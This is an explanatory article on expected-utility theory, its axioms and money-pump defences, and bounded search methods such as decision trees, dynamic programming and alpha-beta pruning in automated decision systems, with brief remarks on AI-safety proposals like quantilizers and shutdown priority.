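# Expected-utility maximisation and bounded search in automated decision systems

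## How a machine chooses among options

An automated decision system is a program that selects actions without a person approving each one. Examples include route planners, chess programs, trading software and AI agents built on language models. Most of the vocabulary for describing these systems comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice that philosophers, economists and statisticians share. Its best-known rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Before a program can compare its options, it has to find them and work out their consequences. This takes time, and at some point the program has to stop and act. Decision theory had mostly left this problem aside before computer scientists ran into it. Researchers have proposed four rather different ways for a program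 to handle it.

### The parts of a decision

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, listed what a model of choice generally needs. It needs the options open to the chooser and the narrower set that the chooser considers. It also needs the possible outcomes and a utility for each, which is a number measuring how good the outcome is by the standard the decision is meant to serve. Finally, it needs information about which outcomes may follow from each option and, if known, their probabilities.

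To choose among options, a machine needs a search procedure, an evaluation function and a stopping rule. The search procedure generates and compares options, or whole sequences of actions, before the machine acts. The evaluation function estimates the value of an option or a future position, and it matters most where the program cannot follow the consequences to their end. The stopping rule, which can be as simple as a time limit, determines when the program stops searching and acts on what it has found.

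Simon distinguished the options that exist from the options under consideration. The distinction is easy to overlook because the two sets are the same in textbook examples. They are also the same for a single move in chess, where the rules give a complete list of legal moves. A program that plans a week of deliveries or drafts a contract has no such list, so it has to generate its own candidates and can choose only among those.

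### One choice, worked through

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take either of two roads. Route A is a short mountain road. With probability 0.9 it is clear and the trip is worth +10; with probability 0.1 a rockfall blocks it, the vehicle is stuck overnight, and the outcome is worth −50. Route B is the long road through the valley, worth 3 for certain. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

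EU(A) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4

EU(B) = 1 × 3 = 3

Route A wins by a point. Now let the probability of a rockfall be 0.12:

EU(A) = 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × (−50) = 8.8 − 6 = 2.8

Route B is the better choice. The preferred route changes at a closure probability of 7/60, a little under 0.117, so the decision depends on a difference of less than two percentage points in an estimated probability. A hundred past trips would be too few to distinguish a 10% closure rate from a 12% one.

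The +10 and the −50 are utilities, which need not correspond to amounts of money. The −50 might include the harm of a missed delivery to a hospital, which has no obvious price. Zappia (2026), in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*, traces the distinction to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 to value a gamble by the average utility of its winnings instead of the average winnings, then the conventional measure. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the stranded vehicle counted as −100, the three outcomes would still rank the same, but route A's expected utility would fall to −1.

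A correct choice can also end badly. On the original numbers, a vehicle that takes route A gets stuck one time in ten, but getting stuck does not prove that the program chose wrongly. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian explain more generally in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that even perfect rationality does not require omniscience, because an agent calculates expected utility from its own beliefs.

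Simon presents the max-min rule as an alternative to maximising expected utility. The rule assumes that the worst possible outcome of each option will occur and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Route A's worst outcome is −50 and route B's is 3, so max-min picks B. The rule is attractive because it needs no probabilities, but it would reject route A even if the chance of a rockfall were one in a million, which most people would think absurd.

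The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes expected utility theory as an account of how people should decide from its frequent use in economics as an account of how they do decide. The theory can also serve as a specification for a machine. Engineers may try to build a program that follows it, whether or not any person ever has.

### Sequences of actions

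Most real decisions involve more than one step. A decision tree diagrams such a decision, with a branch for every choice the decision-maker could make and every event that could follow. YHEC's *Decision tree* (2016), a glossary entry from a health economics consultancy, describes two kinds of junction: choice nodes, where the decision-maker picks a branch, and probability nodes, where chance determines the branch. To solve the tree, the analyst starts from the values at the far ends and works backwards, or "rolls back", to the first decision, taking the weighted average of the branches at each probability node and keeping the best branch at each choice node.

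Give the vehicle a third option. For a cost of 1 it can wait for a road report that is always accurate, and then pick a route. If the report says the mountain road is clear, which happens with probability 0.9, route A is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and route B is worth 3 − 1 = 2, so the vehicle takes A. If the report says that the road is blocked, route A is worth −51 and route B is still worth 2, so it takes B. Rolling back gives

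EU(wait for the report) = 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3

This is more than twice the value of route A alone. The program has found a conditional plan, "wait, then take A if clear and B if not", which a program that compared only the two roads would have missed. Waiting for the report would be worthwhile as long as it reduced utility by less than 5.3. The plan is also much less sensitive to the probability of a rockfall. When that probability changes to 0.12, the plan is worth 8.16 and is still clearly the best option, although the same change reversed the choice between A and B.

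A tree's size depends on its branching, which is the number of alternatives at a node, and its depth, which is the number of steps from the first decision to the end. The road tree has three branches at its root and a depth of three, because its longest path consists of a choice, a report and another choice.

In a game, some of the nodes belong to an opponent. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) shows a tree with three possible moves for White and three replies by Black to each, which makes nine positions, each scored from White's side. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth the lowest score in its group. In Shannon's example those scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the move worth +1. This is the same rolling back as before, except that an opponent's node takes the minimum where a chance node takes an average.

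Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. The lines of play multiply with every level of depth, so no program can follow them all to checkmate. A program has to stop partway and judge the position it has reached, using an evaluation function. Shannon's example function gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn and 0.1 for each legal move, takes off 0.5 for each weak pawn, and then subtracts the opponent's total. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, White has six more legal moves, and everything else is equal, the position scores 5 − 3 + 0.6 = 2.6 for White.

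An exact evaluation function would make deep search unnecessary. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation on the number of matches in each pile shows whether the player to move is winning or losing. A machine with such a function need only look one move ahead and pick a winning position, and Shannon reports that somebody had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly. He doubted that anyone would ever find a simple exact function for chess. He thought the principles behind his formula had "only a kind of statistical validity", and that a good player could contradict any of them with a particular position.

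Such principles are heuristics, rules that take little computation and guide or replace search without guaranteeing the best result. A chess program can use "put rooks on open files" to decide which moves to examine first, or to choose a move outright when there is no time to examine any. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a 1987 workshop paper that went online much later, Horvitz (2013) reserves "approximation" for a method whose margin of error is well defined and uses "heuristic" for one whose performance is uncertain. By these definitions, a heuristic becomes an approximation if somebody works out how far wrong it can go, even though the program has not changed.

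### Three sources of a bad choice

The three most important kinds of error in a machine's decisions need different remedies.

A program may examine too few options. Suppose that a ferry also crosses the valley's lake, that the ferry trip is worth 6 for certain, and that nobody entered ferries in the map. The program compares A and B correctly, picks A at 4, and loses 2 points without being able to detect the loss. Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, an encyclopedia article, lists the human version among the best-documented departures from the ideal: people fail to consider alternatives beyond those that their immediate situation suggests. The theory offers little help because, as Horvitz points out, its axioms concern the consistency of beliefs and preferences and don't specify which possibilities to include in the model. Longer search corrects this error only if the program can generate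 the missing option, which it can't do here because the ferry is not on the map.

The program may also have the right options but estimate their values wrongly. If the true chance of a rockfall is 0.3, route A is worth 7 − 15 = −8, but the program still computes 4. Better records of the road would fix this error, which more computation with the same wrong probability would not correct. In chess, more computation can correct a wrong estimate. When White captures a queen in the middle of an exchange, a piece count puts White nine points ahead, but Black erases the lead by taking the white queen on the next move. Shannon proposed applying the evaluation function only to quiet positions and following any exchange to its end before scoring it.

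The last kind of error lies in the utility function, which may leave out something that matters. Suppose route A runs through a village where night traffic wakes everybody. The company that owns the vehicle would count that as a loss of 2, but nobody asked it, so the utility function omits the loss. By the company's own standard, route A is worth 2 and route B is worth 3, yet the program picks A after a complete search with accurate probabilities. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, gives a larger example in an abstract that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reprints. A program has to make money on the stock market, and its utility function gives no weight to whether its trades cause a crash.

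Strictly speaking, such a program maximises a proxy, a measurable score used in place of what the designers want, rather than utility in the sense above. A proxy is easy to confuse with an evaluation function because the same formula can serve as either. A chess program that counts pieces to estimate who will win is using the count as an evaluation function, and checkmate overrides the estimate. If the designers had made the piece count the goal, the program would pass up a checkmate that required sacrificing its queen. Shannon guarded against this by giving the king a value of 200, more than all the other terms together. An error in an evaluation function tends to shrink as the program looks further ahead and reaches actual outcomes. Looking further ahead can't correct for a term missing from the goal, because the program never computes that term. A stronger search may even do harm by finding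 a profitable but ruinous trade that a weaker one would have missed.

### Four views of how to choose

The oldest view is that a machine should maximise expected utility as nearly as it can. Russell and Subramanian credit its formal basis to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, in work published in 1931, and to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Anyone whose preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out, chooses as if maximising expected utility.

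A second school seeks to optimise the computation as well as the action. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "type II" rationality for maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. Horvitz applied the idea to computer systems that must act under time pressure, where a rough method may be more useful than a complete analysis that arrives late. Russell and Subramanian then proposed optimising the whole decision-making program instead of each decision, and sought the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment.

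Simon proposed what he called satisficing, in which the chooser sets an aspiration level for what is good enough, searches until an option meets it, and takes that option. A vehicle with an aspiration level of 3 that considered route B before route A would take B without working out A's value.

Taylor proposed deliberately limiting optimisation for safety. Her quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of actions, such as those people usually take.

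These views overlap more than their names suggest. Russell and Subramanian quote a later paper by Simon that describes the global problem as finding the best decision "net of computational costs", which is very close to Good's position. MIRI presents Taylor's proposal as a way to make satisficing precise, but Taylor and Simon have different motives. Simon's chooser stops early because information and computation are scarce, and it would have much less reason to do so with unlimited amounts of both. Taylor is concerned that the utility function may be missing something, and a faster computer would not remove that concern.

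## The case for maximising expected utility

In the example of the two roads, the delivery company combined its utilities and probabilities by averaging, which is not obviously the right method. A cautious company might want to give the rockfall more weight than its probability of 0.1.

One defence of averaging is that it tends to give better results in the long run. Over 1,000 trips, route A should yield a total utility of about 4,000, against exactly 3,000 for route B. Route A does worse only if rocks block the road 117 times or more, which has a probability of about 4%. This is a good argument for a machine that makes the same small decision every day. It is a weak one for a decision that comes up once, or for one whose worst outcome would put the company out of business. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument applies to single decisions too. They showed that an agent whose preferences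 meet four conditions already ranks its options by expected utility, even if it has never calculated one.

### The four axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the rivals to expected utility states the conditions, or axioms, for preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any list of outcomes with a probability for each, so taking the mountain road counts as one.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks lottery A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C.

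Continuity rules out infinitely large differences in value. The company prefers a clear run over the mountain to the valley road, and the valley road to a night stuck behind the rocks. By continuity, there must be some probability of a clear run at which it is indifferent between the two roads. That probability is 53/60, or about 0.883, because the company's choice changed at a closure probability of 7/60.

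Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third can't reverse the preference between them. Suppose the company prefers the valley road on a wet day, then learns that the customer has a 50% chance of cancelling before the vehicle leaves. A cancellation has the same result whichever road the company planned to use, so the company should still plan to use the valley road.

### From preferences to utilities

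The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high as the second's.

The proof constructs the utility function by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any outcome ranked between these two and some gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility, which is 0.883 for the valley road. By independence, replacing every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble doesn't change how the agent ranks the lottery. The result is a single gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Its chance of yielding the best outcome is the sum of the p's, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome,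 and that sum is the lottery's expected utility.

Route A is already a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, with a 0.9 chance of the best. Since 0.9 is greater than 0.883, the company takes the mountain road, as before. Multiplying the new utilities by 60 and subtracting 50 recovers the original 10, 3 and −50. The two scales are equally good, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the theorem fixes the utilities only up to such a change of scale.

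According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, expected utility is a way to assess the results of decision procedures, and a rational agent need only act as if it maximised expected utility. The theorem does not require the agent to run this calculation. A program that looked up every choice in a stored table would count as rational if its choices were consistent with one another. The theorem also does not restrict what the agent wants, so a vehicle that preferred being stuck behind rocks could satisfy all four axioms.

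### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with stated probabilities, but few real decisions do. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences. His agent chooses among acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. For example, cracking another egg into an omelette produces a large omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten.

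An agent's bets reveal the probabilities it assigns to events. Suppose a program is indifferent between winning a prize if the mountain road is closed tomorrow and winning the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn is red, where 12 of the 100 balls are red. The program is then treating a closure as 12% likely, even if there are no records of past rockfalls. Savage's axioms include counterparts of the four above. The counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle, by which a preference between two acts can depend only on the states where their outcomes differ. An agent that satisfies his axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility with a single probability function and a utility function.

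Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this separation of belief from taste assumes the value of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs. Snow chains are worth more on an icy day, so a program that bets on "chains if it's icy" may consider ice likely or may value chains more when there is ice. Savage's axioms also don't guarantee that the probabilities are accurate. The program that put the chance of a rockfall at 0.1 when it was 0.3 could have satisfied all of them.

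Many people's bets don't fit any single probability function. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies that they give black a probability below 1/3. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies that they give black a probability above 1/3. One alternative uses a set of probability functions and ranks each act by its lowest expected utility across the set, which reproduces both preferences. Some philosophers reply that disliking unknown odds is not a good practical reason to depart from maximising expected utility.

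### The money pump

The axioms need their own defence, since an agent could disregard them. The best-known defence is that agents who violate them can lose money and get nothing in return.

Suppose a purchasing program compares vans on price, range and capacity, and prefers whichever of two vans wins on more of these. Van A beats B on price and capacity, B beats C on price and range, and C beats A on range and capacity. The program therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with van A and 100 in its account, and a dealer charges 1 for each trade:

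- It pays 1 to trade A for C, leaving 99.
- It pays 1 to trade C for B, leaving 98.
- It pays 1 to trade B for A, leaving 97.

The program has the van it started with and 3 less in the bank, although it preferred each new van to the one before by more than the fee. After 33 rounds it has 1 left. No dealer could do this to a program with transitive preferences, because that program would count the final trade in the cycle as a loss.

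A program can lose money to the dealer even if it foresees every offer. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) addresses agents that reason backwards from the last offer. A pump of this kind gives the program three offers in turn. It can pay 1 to keep van A and end the dealing. If it refuses, it can swap A for B and end the dealing. If it refuses again, it chooses between C and A for free. The program foresees that it would take C at the last offer, so its choice at the second is between B and C, and it would take B. Its choice at the first offer is therefore between B and keeping A for a fee of 1, and it pays. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing the first two offers and choosing A at the last.

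Gustafsson (2022) claims in *Money-Pump Arguments* to have compelling money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but not against agents that violate continuity. An agent that violates continuity might refuse any chance of a catastrophe, however small. It would then pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, and also to avoid a risk of one in a billion. The agent has not been money-pumped, because it gets a lower risk in return for its penny, even if the payment looks extravagant.

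Money-pump arguments serve a different purpose from the representation theorem, though writers on AI have sometimes conflated the two. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that the theorem does not mention losing money. It shows that an agent violating an axiom isn't an expected-utility maximiser, but not that the agent has any cause for regret. Money-pump arguments are needed to show that, and they rest on further assumptions about how the agent handles a series of choices.

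### Options that an agent cannot compare

Completeness has the weakest claim of the axioms to be a rule of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* calls it "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality". Someone choosing between a career in the army and one in the priesthood may prefer neither without being indifferent. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher army salary should settle the matter, and it usually doesn't.

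The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that expected utility still holds in a weaker form without completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two options. A set of utility functions replaces the single one, and each function fills in the missing comparisons in a different way. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. When the functions disagree, the choice depends on which further rule the agent follows. Suppose one function ranks three options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. A strict rule permits only A and C, because each is ranked first by one of the functions. A looser rule also permits B, because no option ranks above it under both functions.

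Defenders of completeness have two replies. The first is that the gaps reflect only ignorance, so a chooser who doesn't know which career is better should assign probabilities to the possibilities and maximise expected utility as usual. The second is a money pump. Someone who can't compare the army with the priesthood might swap an army post for a parish, then swap the parish for the same army post at lower pay, ending up with a worse job than the one they gave up. But nothing forces them to make both swaps, and a policy of never taking an option worse than one already turned down would prevent the loss. The pump therefore works only if the agent ignores its past choices or if such a policy is irrational. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice, the practice of sticking to a plan one would otherwise abandon.

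The question matters in practice for training language models, where developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a model on the replies. Benavoli and colleagues prove that people who have to pick between answers they find incomparable will appear irrational from their replies, because they may pick differently on another occasion. Letting people reply "I can't compare these" would avoid the mistaken conclusion that they are irrational. To design systems that accept shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues give up continuity rather than completeness, so that an instruction to shut down takes absolute priority over the system's other tasks.

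### Allais, Buchak and risk

The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard case against independence in 1953. A lottery has 100 tickets, and the four options pay as follows.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

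Most people prefer L1 to L2, since a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer L4 to L3, because L4 makes them rich for certain. No utility function is consistent with both preferences. If the utility of $0 is zero, preferring L1 to L2 means that 0.1 × u($5m) is greater than 0.11 × u($1m). Preferring L4 to L3 means that u($1m) is greater than 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.1 × u($5m), so 0.11 × u($1m) is greater than 0.1 × u($5m), which contradicts the first inequality. The table shows why the preferences conflict. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option one picks, so by the sure-thing principle they should make no difference, and the two choices are identical on the remaining tickets.

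Some defenders conclude that most people are making a mistake. Others reconcile the preferences with the theory by describing the outcomes more fully. The loser in L3 gets nothing and also regrets giving up a certain million, which is worse than just getting nothing. This removes the contradiction, but anyone free to redescribe outcomes can make almost any pattern of choice look consistent.

The philosopher Lara Buchak takes the preferences at face value and changes the rule. In her theory of risk-weighted expected utility, an agent has a risk function r as well as utilities and probabilities. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much. For route A this gives

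−50 + r(0.9) × 60

If r(p) = p, the result is 4, the ordinary expected utility. A cautious company might have r(p) = p². Route A is then worth −50 + 0.81 × 60 = −1.4, and the company takes the valley road. It would take the mountain route only if the chance of a rockfall were below about 6%. This rule is less cautious than Simon's max-min rule, which rejects the mountain at any positive risk.

The same function accommodates the Allais choices. Let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. L1 is then worth 0.02 and L2 about 0.012, while L3 is worth 0.9901 and L4 is worth 1, which matches what most people choose. Buchak's theory also addresses a problem for expected utility theory, which can explain a dislike of risk only by supposing that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that, on this explanation, someone who would turn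 down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

The defender's best reply is that an expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse free information that affects only its own choice, while the agent with r(p) = p² sometimes does. Suppose that this agent faces L3 and L4, and somebody offers to tell it for free whether its ticket is among the first 11. If it is, L3 offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which the agent values at about 1.65, against 1 for the certain million, so it would take L3. Otherwise it gets $1 million either way. Accepting the information therefore amounts to accepting L3, which the agent values at 0.9901 beforehand, against 1 for L4. By its own valuation, it does better to choose L4 without being told. This is a real drawback in a machine that is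 supposed to check the road before setting out. An agent could avoid it by committing to L4 in advance and keeping to that plan after learning about its ticket, which is resolute choice again.

### Whether advanced AI will maximise expected utility

Some writers on AI safety, including Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have turned this argument about how agents ought to choose into a prediction about how advanced AI systems will behave. They reason that developers and market competition will push strongly for competent systems, and that being open to a money pump is a form of incompetence, so advanced systems will end up acting as if they maximised expected utility. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2025) concludes that this argument fails as it stands.

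The argument has no money pump for continuity. A larger gap is its assumption that advanced systems will avoid every pump. A flaw in a system's preferences does it no harm unless somebody knows of it, wants to exploit it and has the goods to trade. Such a person could usually exploit the system more easily in other ways, such as by lying to it. Removing the flaw also takes effort that could have improved the system in other ways, and exact maximisation may require more computing power than any machine has. Bales notes that company boards survive fierce competition even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce the same cycle as the purchasing program's three criteria. He treats this as only suggestive, which seems right. Nobody has measured how the benefits of removing such flaws compare with the drawbacks for an AI system.

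His most damaging point is that the prediction has no content on its own, because with no limits on what may count as an outcome, some utility function fits any behaviour. Suppose an agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. This could be a textbook money pump, or the agent could value a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two, in which case it got exactly what it wanted. To predict anything, one must first know roughly what kinds of utility function advanced systems will have, and most of the prediction's content would come from that knowledge.

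Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that pressure for competence may push systems towards expected-utility maximisation, particularly in situations they often meet or where people are likely to exploit them. His point about content weakens the theory much less as a design standard than as a forecast, because an engineer who writes down a utility function has already supplied the missing restriction.

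Whether engineers should write one down is a separate dispute. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. He relies on results in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be put in numbers:

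- Start with 1,000 people whose lives are excellent, at a welfare level of 100.
- Raise them all to 101 and add a million people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Everybody already there is better off and the newcomers have lives worth having, so this seems no worse.
- Replace that population with an equal one of the same size, with everybody at level 2. Total welfare rises and the inequality goes, so this seems at least as good.
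- Raise everybody to level 3, which is plainly better.

By transitivity, a population of a million people with lives barely worth living is better than the original thousand with excellent lives. Most people find that unacceptable and would rank the original thousand at least as high, which completes a cycle. Any complete and transitive ranking must therefore reject at least one of these four judgements.

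Eckersley proposes that the system's objectives should reflect the conflict. The objectives could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that they must then leave at least two of the comparisons in the circle unranked, because ranking all but one pair would determine the last by transitivity. Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so at least one judgement must have a probability of 1/4 or more of being wrong.

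The theorems are sound, but they concern completeness, not averaging. A risk-weighted agent with a complete ranking would face the same circle. Some philosophers keep the ranking and accept the conclusion about the huge population. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that conclusion into a machine while people disagree so widely. But a system that leaves outcomes unranked still has to do something, and he concedes that no available policy, such as waiting, asking a person or choosing at random, is ideal.

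### The cost of comparing options

The axioms describe preferences that an agent already has, but finding out what one prefers takes work. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, observes that the axiomatic tradition treats the agent as a black box, although thinking and planning use time and energy. Savage recognised this difficulty in a 1967 draft, where he imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from what the person already knows, so they would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would end in paradox, but he could not prove it.

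## Why exhaustive evaluation fails, and how it is approximated

Savage's bettor had to compute one digit. A program that rolls back a decision tree has to value every position at the far end of it, and the number of positions multiplies with each level. Take 35 legal moves in each position, a common round figure for chess and a little above Shannon's estimate. Looking one move ahead means scoring 35 positions, and looking two ahead means scoring 1,225. Ten moves ahead, five for each player, there are

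35^10 ≈ 2.8 × 10^15

positions. At a million a second, a machine would need about 87 years to score them. A machine a thousand times faster would finish in a month, but even with the full 87 years it would see less than two moves further. A game of 40 moves a side is 80 levels deep, and 35^80 is a number with 124 digits.

Faster hardware won't close a gap of that size, so programs that plan well omit part of the exhaustive evaluation. The methods differ in what they omit and in what can still be proved about the answer.

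### Counting states instead of histories

Part of the explosion is avoidable because many branches of the tree lead to the same place. Suppose the delivery vehicle drives through a network of 1,000 junctions with four roads out of each, and plans 20 junctions ahead. There are 4^20 possible routes, about a trillion. But at every step the vehicle is at one of only 1,000 junctions, and the best way to continue from a junction doesn't depend on how the vehicle got there. With dynamic programming, the program works out the value of each junction with one step left, uses those values to find the values with two steps left, and so on. This takes 1,000 × 4 × 20 = 80,000 small calculations.

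The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, defines by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the expected reward for each move. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. With t steps left, the value of a state s is

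V_t(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{t−1}(s′) ]

where R is the expected reward for taking action a and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the familiar rolling back, except that the program stores one value per state and reuses it. If the process has no end, a discount factor γ below 1 multiplies the value of the next state, so that distant rewards count for less.

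### How hard planning is

An agent that can always see which state it is in can compute an optimal policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, in polynomial time. This means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) added to this known result by showing that the problem is complete for the class P, which most likely means that many processors working in parallel couldn't speed it up dramatically.

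A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow, because the size of the problem includes the number of states, and each new variable multiplies that number. If the vehicle carries 30 parcels and each may or may not have reached its customer, there are about a billion combinations of parcels for every junction, or a trillion states in all. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, prove that for some very compact ways of describing a problem, no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description.

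Planning becomes much harder when the agent can't see the state. Suppose a sensor on the mountain road is right 80% of the time, and the prior probability of a rockfall is 0.1. After a reading of "blocked", the probability of a rockfall is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

and after a reading of "clear" it is about 0.03. The program now has to plan in terms of these probabilities, which depend on every reading so far. If the road's condition can change between readings, their order matters too, and 20 readings can form about a million different sequences.

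Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this partially observed problem, over a fixed number of steps, is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Nobody has proved that such problems require more than polynomial time, but few computer scientists doubt it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that a program with polynomial memory and polynomial time for each decision most likely could not act optimally, even after unlimited computation in advance.

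One remedy is to search only for policies short enough to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this lowers the difficulty to a class between NP and PSPACE, which still has no known efficient method.

When a decision process has no fixed end, some questions about it have no general method of solution. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, considered agents that act for an unlimited or unspecified time and have only probabilistic information about the state. They showed that no algorithm can decide, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. Their result extends to discounted rewards, but it matters less there because a program can ignore everything beyond a distant enough horizon and still come within any chosen margin of the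 best value. However, the program can't always tell whether the best value is above or below an exact threshold.

These are all worst-case results. They show that no efficient method is likely to solve every problem of a given kind, but many real problems may still be easy.

### Skipping branches that cannot matter

Alpha-beta pruning reduces the search without changing its answer. In Shannon's small tree, White has three moves worth +1, −7 and −6, and Black has three replies to each. The program examines the best move first and finds that it is worth +1. For the second move, it happens to score the reply worth −7 first. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or less, which is worse than +1, so White won't play that move and the program can skip the other two replies. If it also starts the third group with the reply worth −6, it can drop that move too, and it scores five positions instead of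 nine.

Alpha-beta pruning is named after two numbers the program tracks as it searches. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, and beta is the highest score Black has to allow White. The program stops examining a position once it can show that the position's value lies outside the range between alpha and beta.

With b moves in each position and an even depth d, the smallest number of final positions that the program must score is 2 × b^(d/2) − 1. In the larger example this is

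2 × 35^5 − 1 ≈ 1.05 × 10^8

which takes 105 seconds instead of 87 years. To get this saving, the program has to examine the best moves first, which it can't do reliably without already knowing the answer. In Shannon's tree, a program that took White's moves from worst to best would score all nine positions. Chess programs therefore use heuristics for the order, such as trying captures early or starting with the move that looked best in a shallower search. A bad heuristic here wastes time but can't change the result, so this is an unusually safe place to use one.

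The growth remains exponential. At depth 20, even perfect ordering leaves 5.5 × 10^15 positions, which would take 175 years to examine. Chance also weakens the method, because an average depends on all of its outcomes. The program can stop calculating an average early only if it has a limit on how good the unexamined outcomes could be. For example, if the chance of a rockfall is 0.12 and no outcome is worth more than 10, route A can be worth at most −6 + 8.8 = 2.8 once the program has scored the blocked case. Route B is worth 3, so the program doesn't need to examine what happens when the road is clear.

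### Stopping at a fixed depth

Even with pruning, a chess program has to stop at a depth limit and rely on its evaluation function. A bound on that function's error also limits how much worse the chosen move can be than the best one. If every estimate at the limit is within half a pawn of the true value, the program's value for each of its own moves is too, because averages, maxima and minima don't enlarge such errors. At worst the program underrates the best move by half a pawn and overrates another by as much, so its choice is at most one pawn worse than the best. Discounting reduces the effect of errors further. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 at ten steps ahead changes today's value by only about 0.35.

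Nobody has such a bound for chess, so a depth-limited chess program is a heuristic in Horvitz's sense. The depth limit also causes a mistake that chess programmers call the horizon effect. Suppose a program searches ten moves ahead and finds that it will lose its queen on the eighth. It may give away two pawns with check, because the forced replies delay the loss of the queen to the twelfth move, beyond the reach of its search. The program scores this as saving the queen, but it will still lose the queen and has lost two pawns as well.

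### Sampling the possible outcomes

When an action has many possible outcomes, a program can sample them instead of listing them all. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng developed sparse sampling, which needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state. From the current state, the program runs the simulator C times for each of its A actions, then does the same from every resulting state, down to a depth of H. It then works back up the tree, using the average over the C samples in place of the exact expectation.

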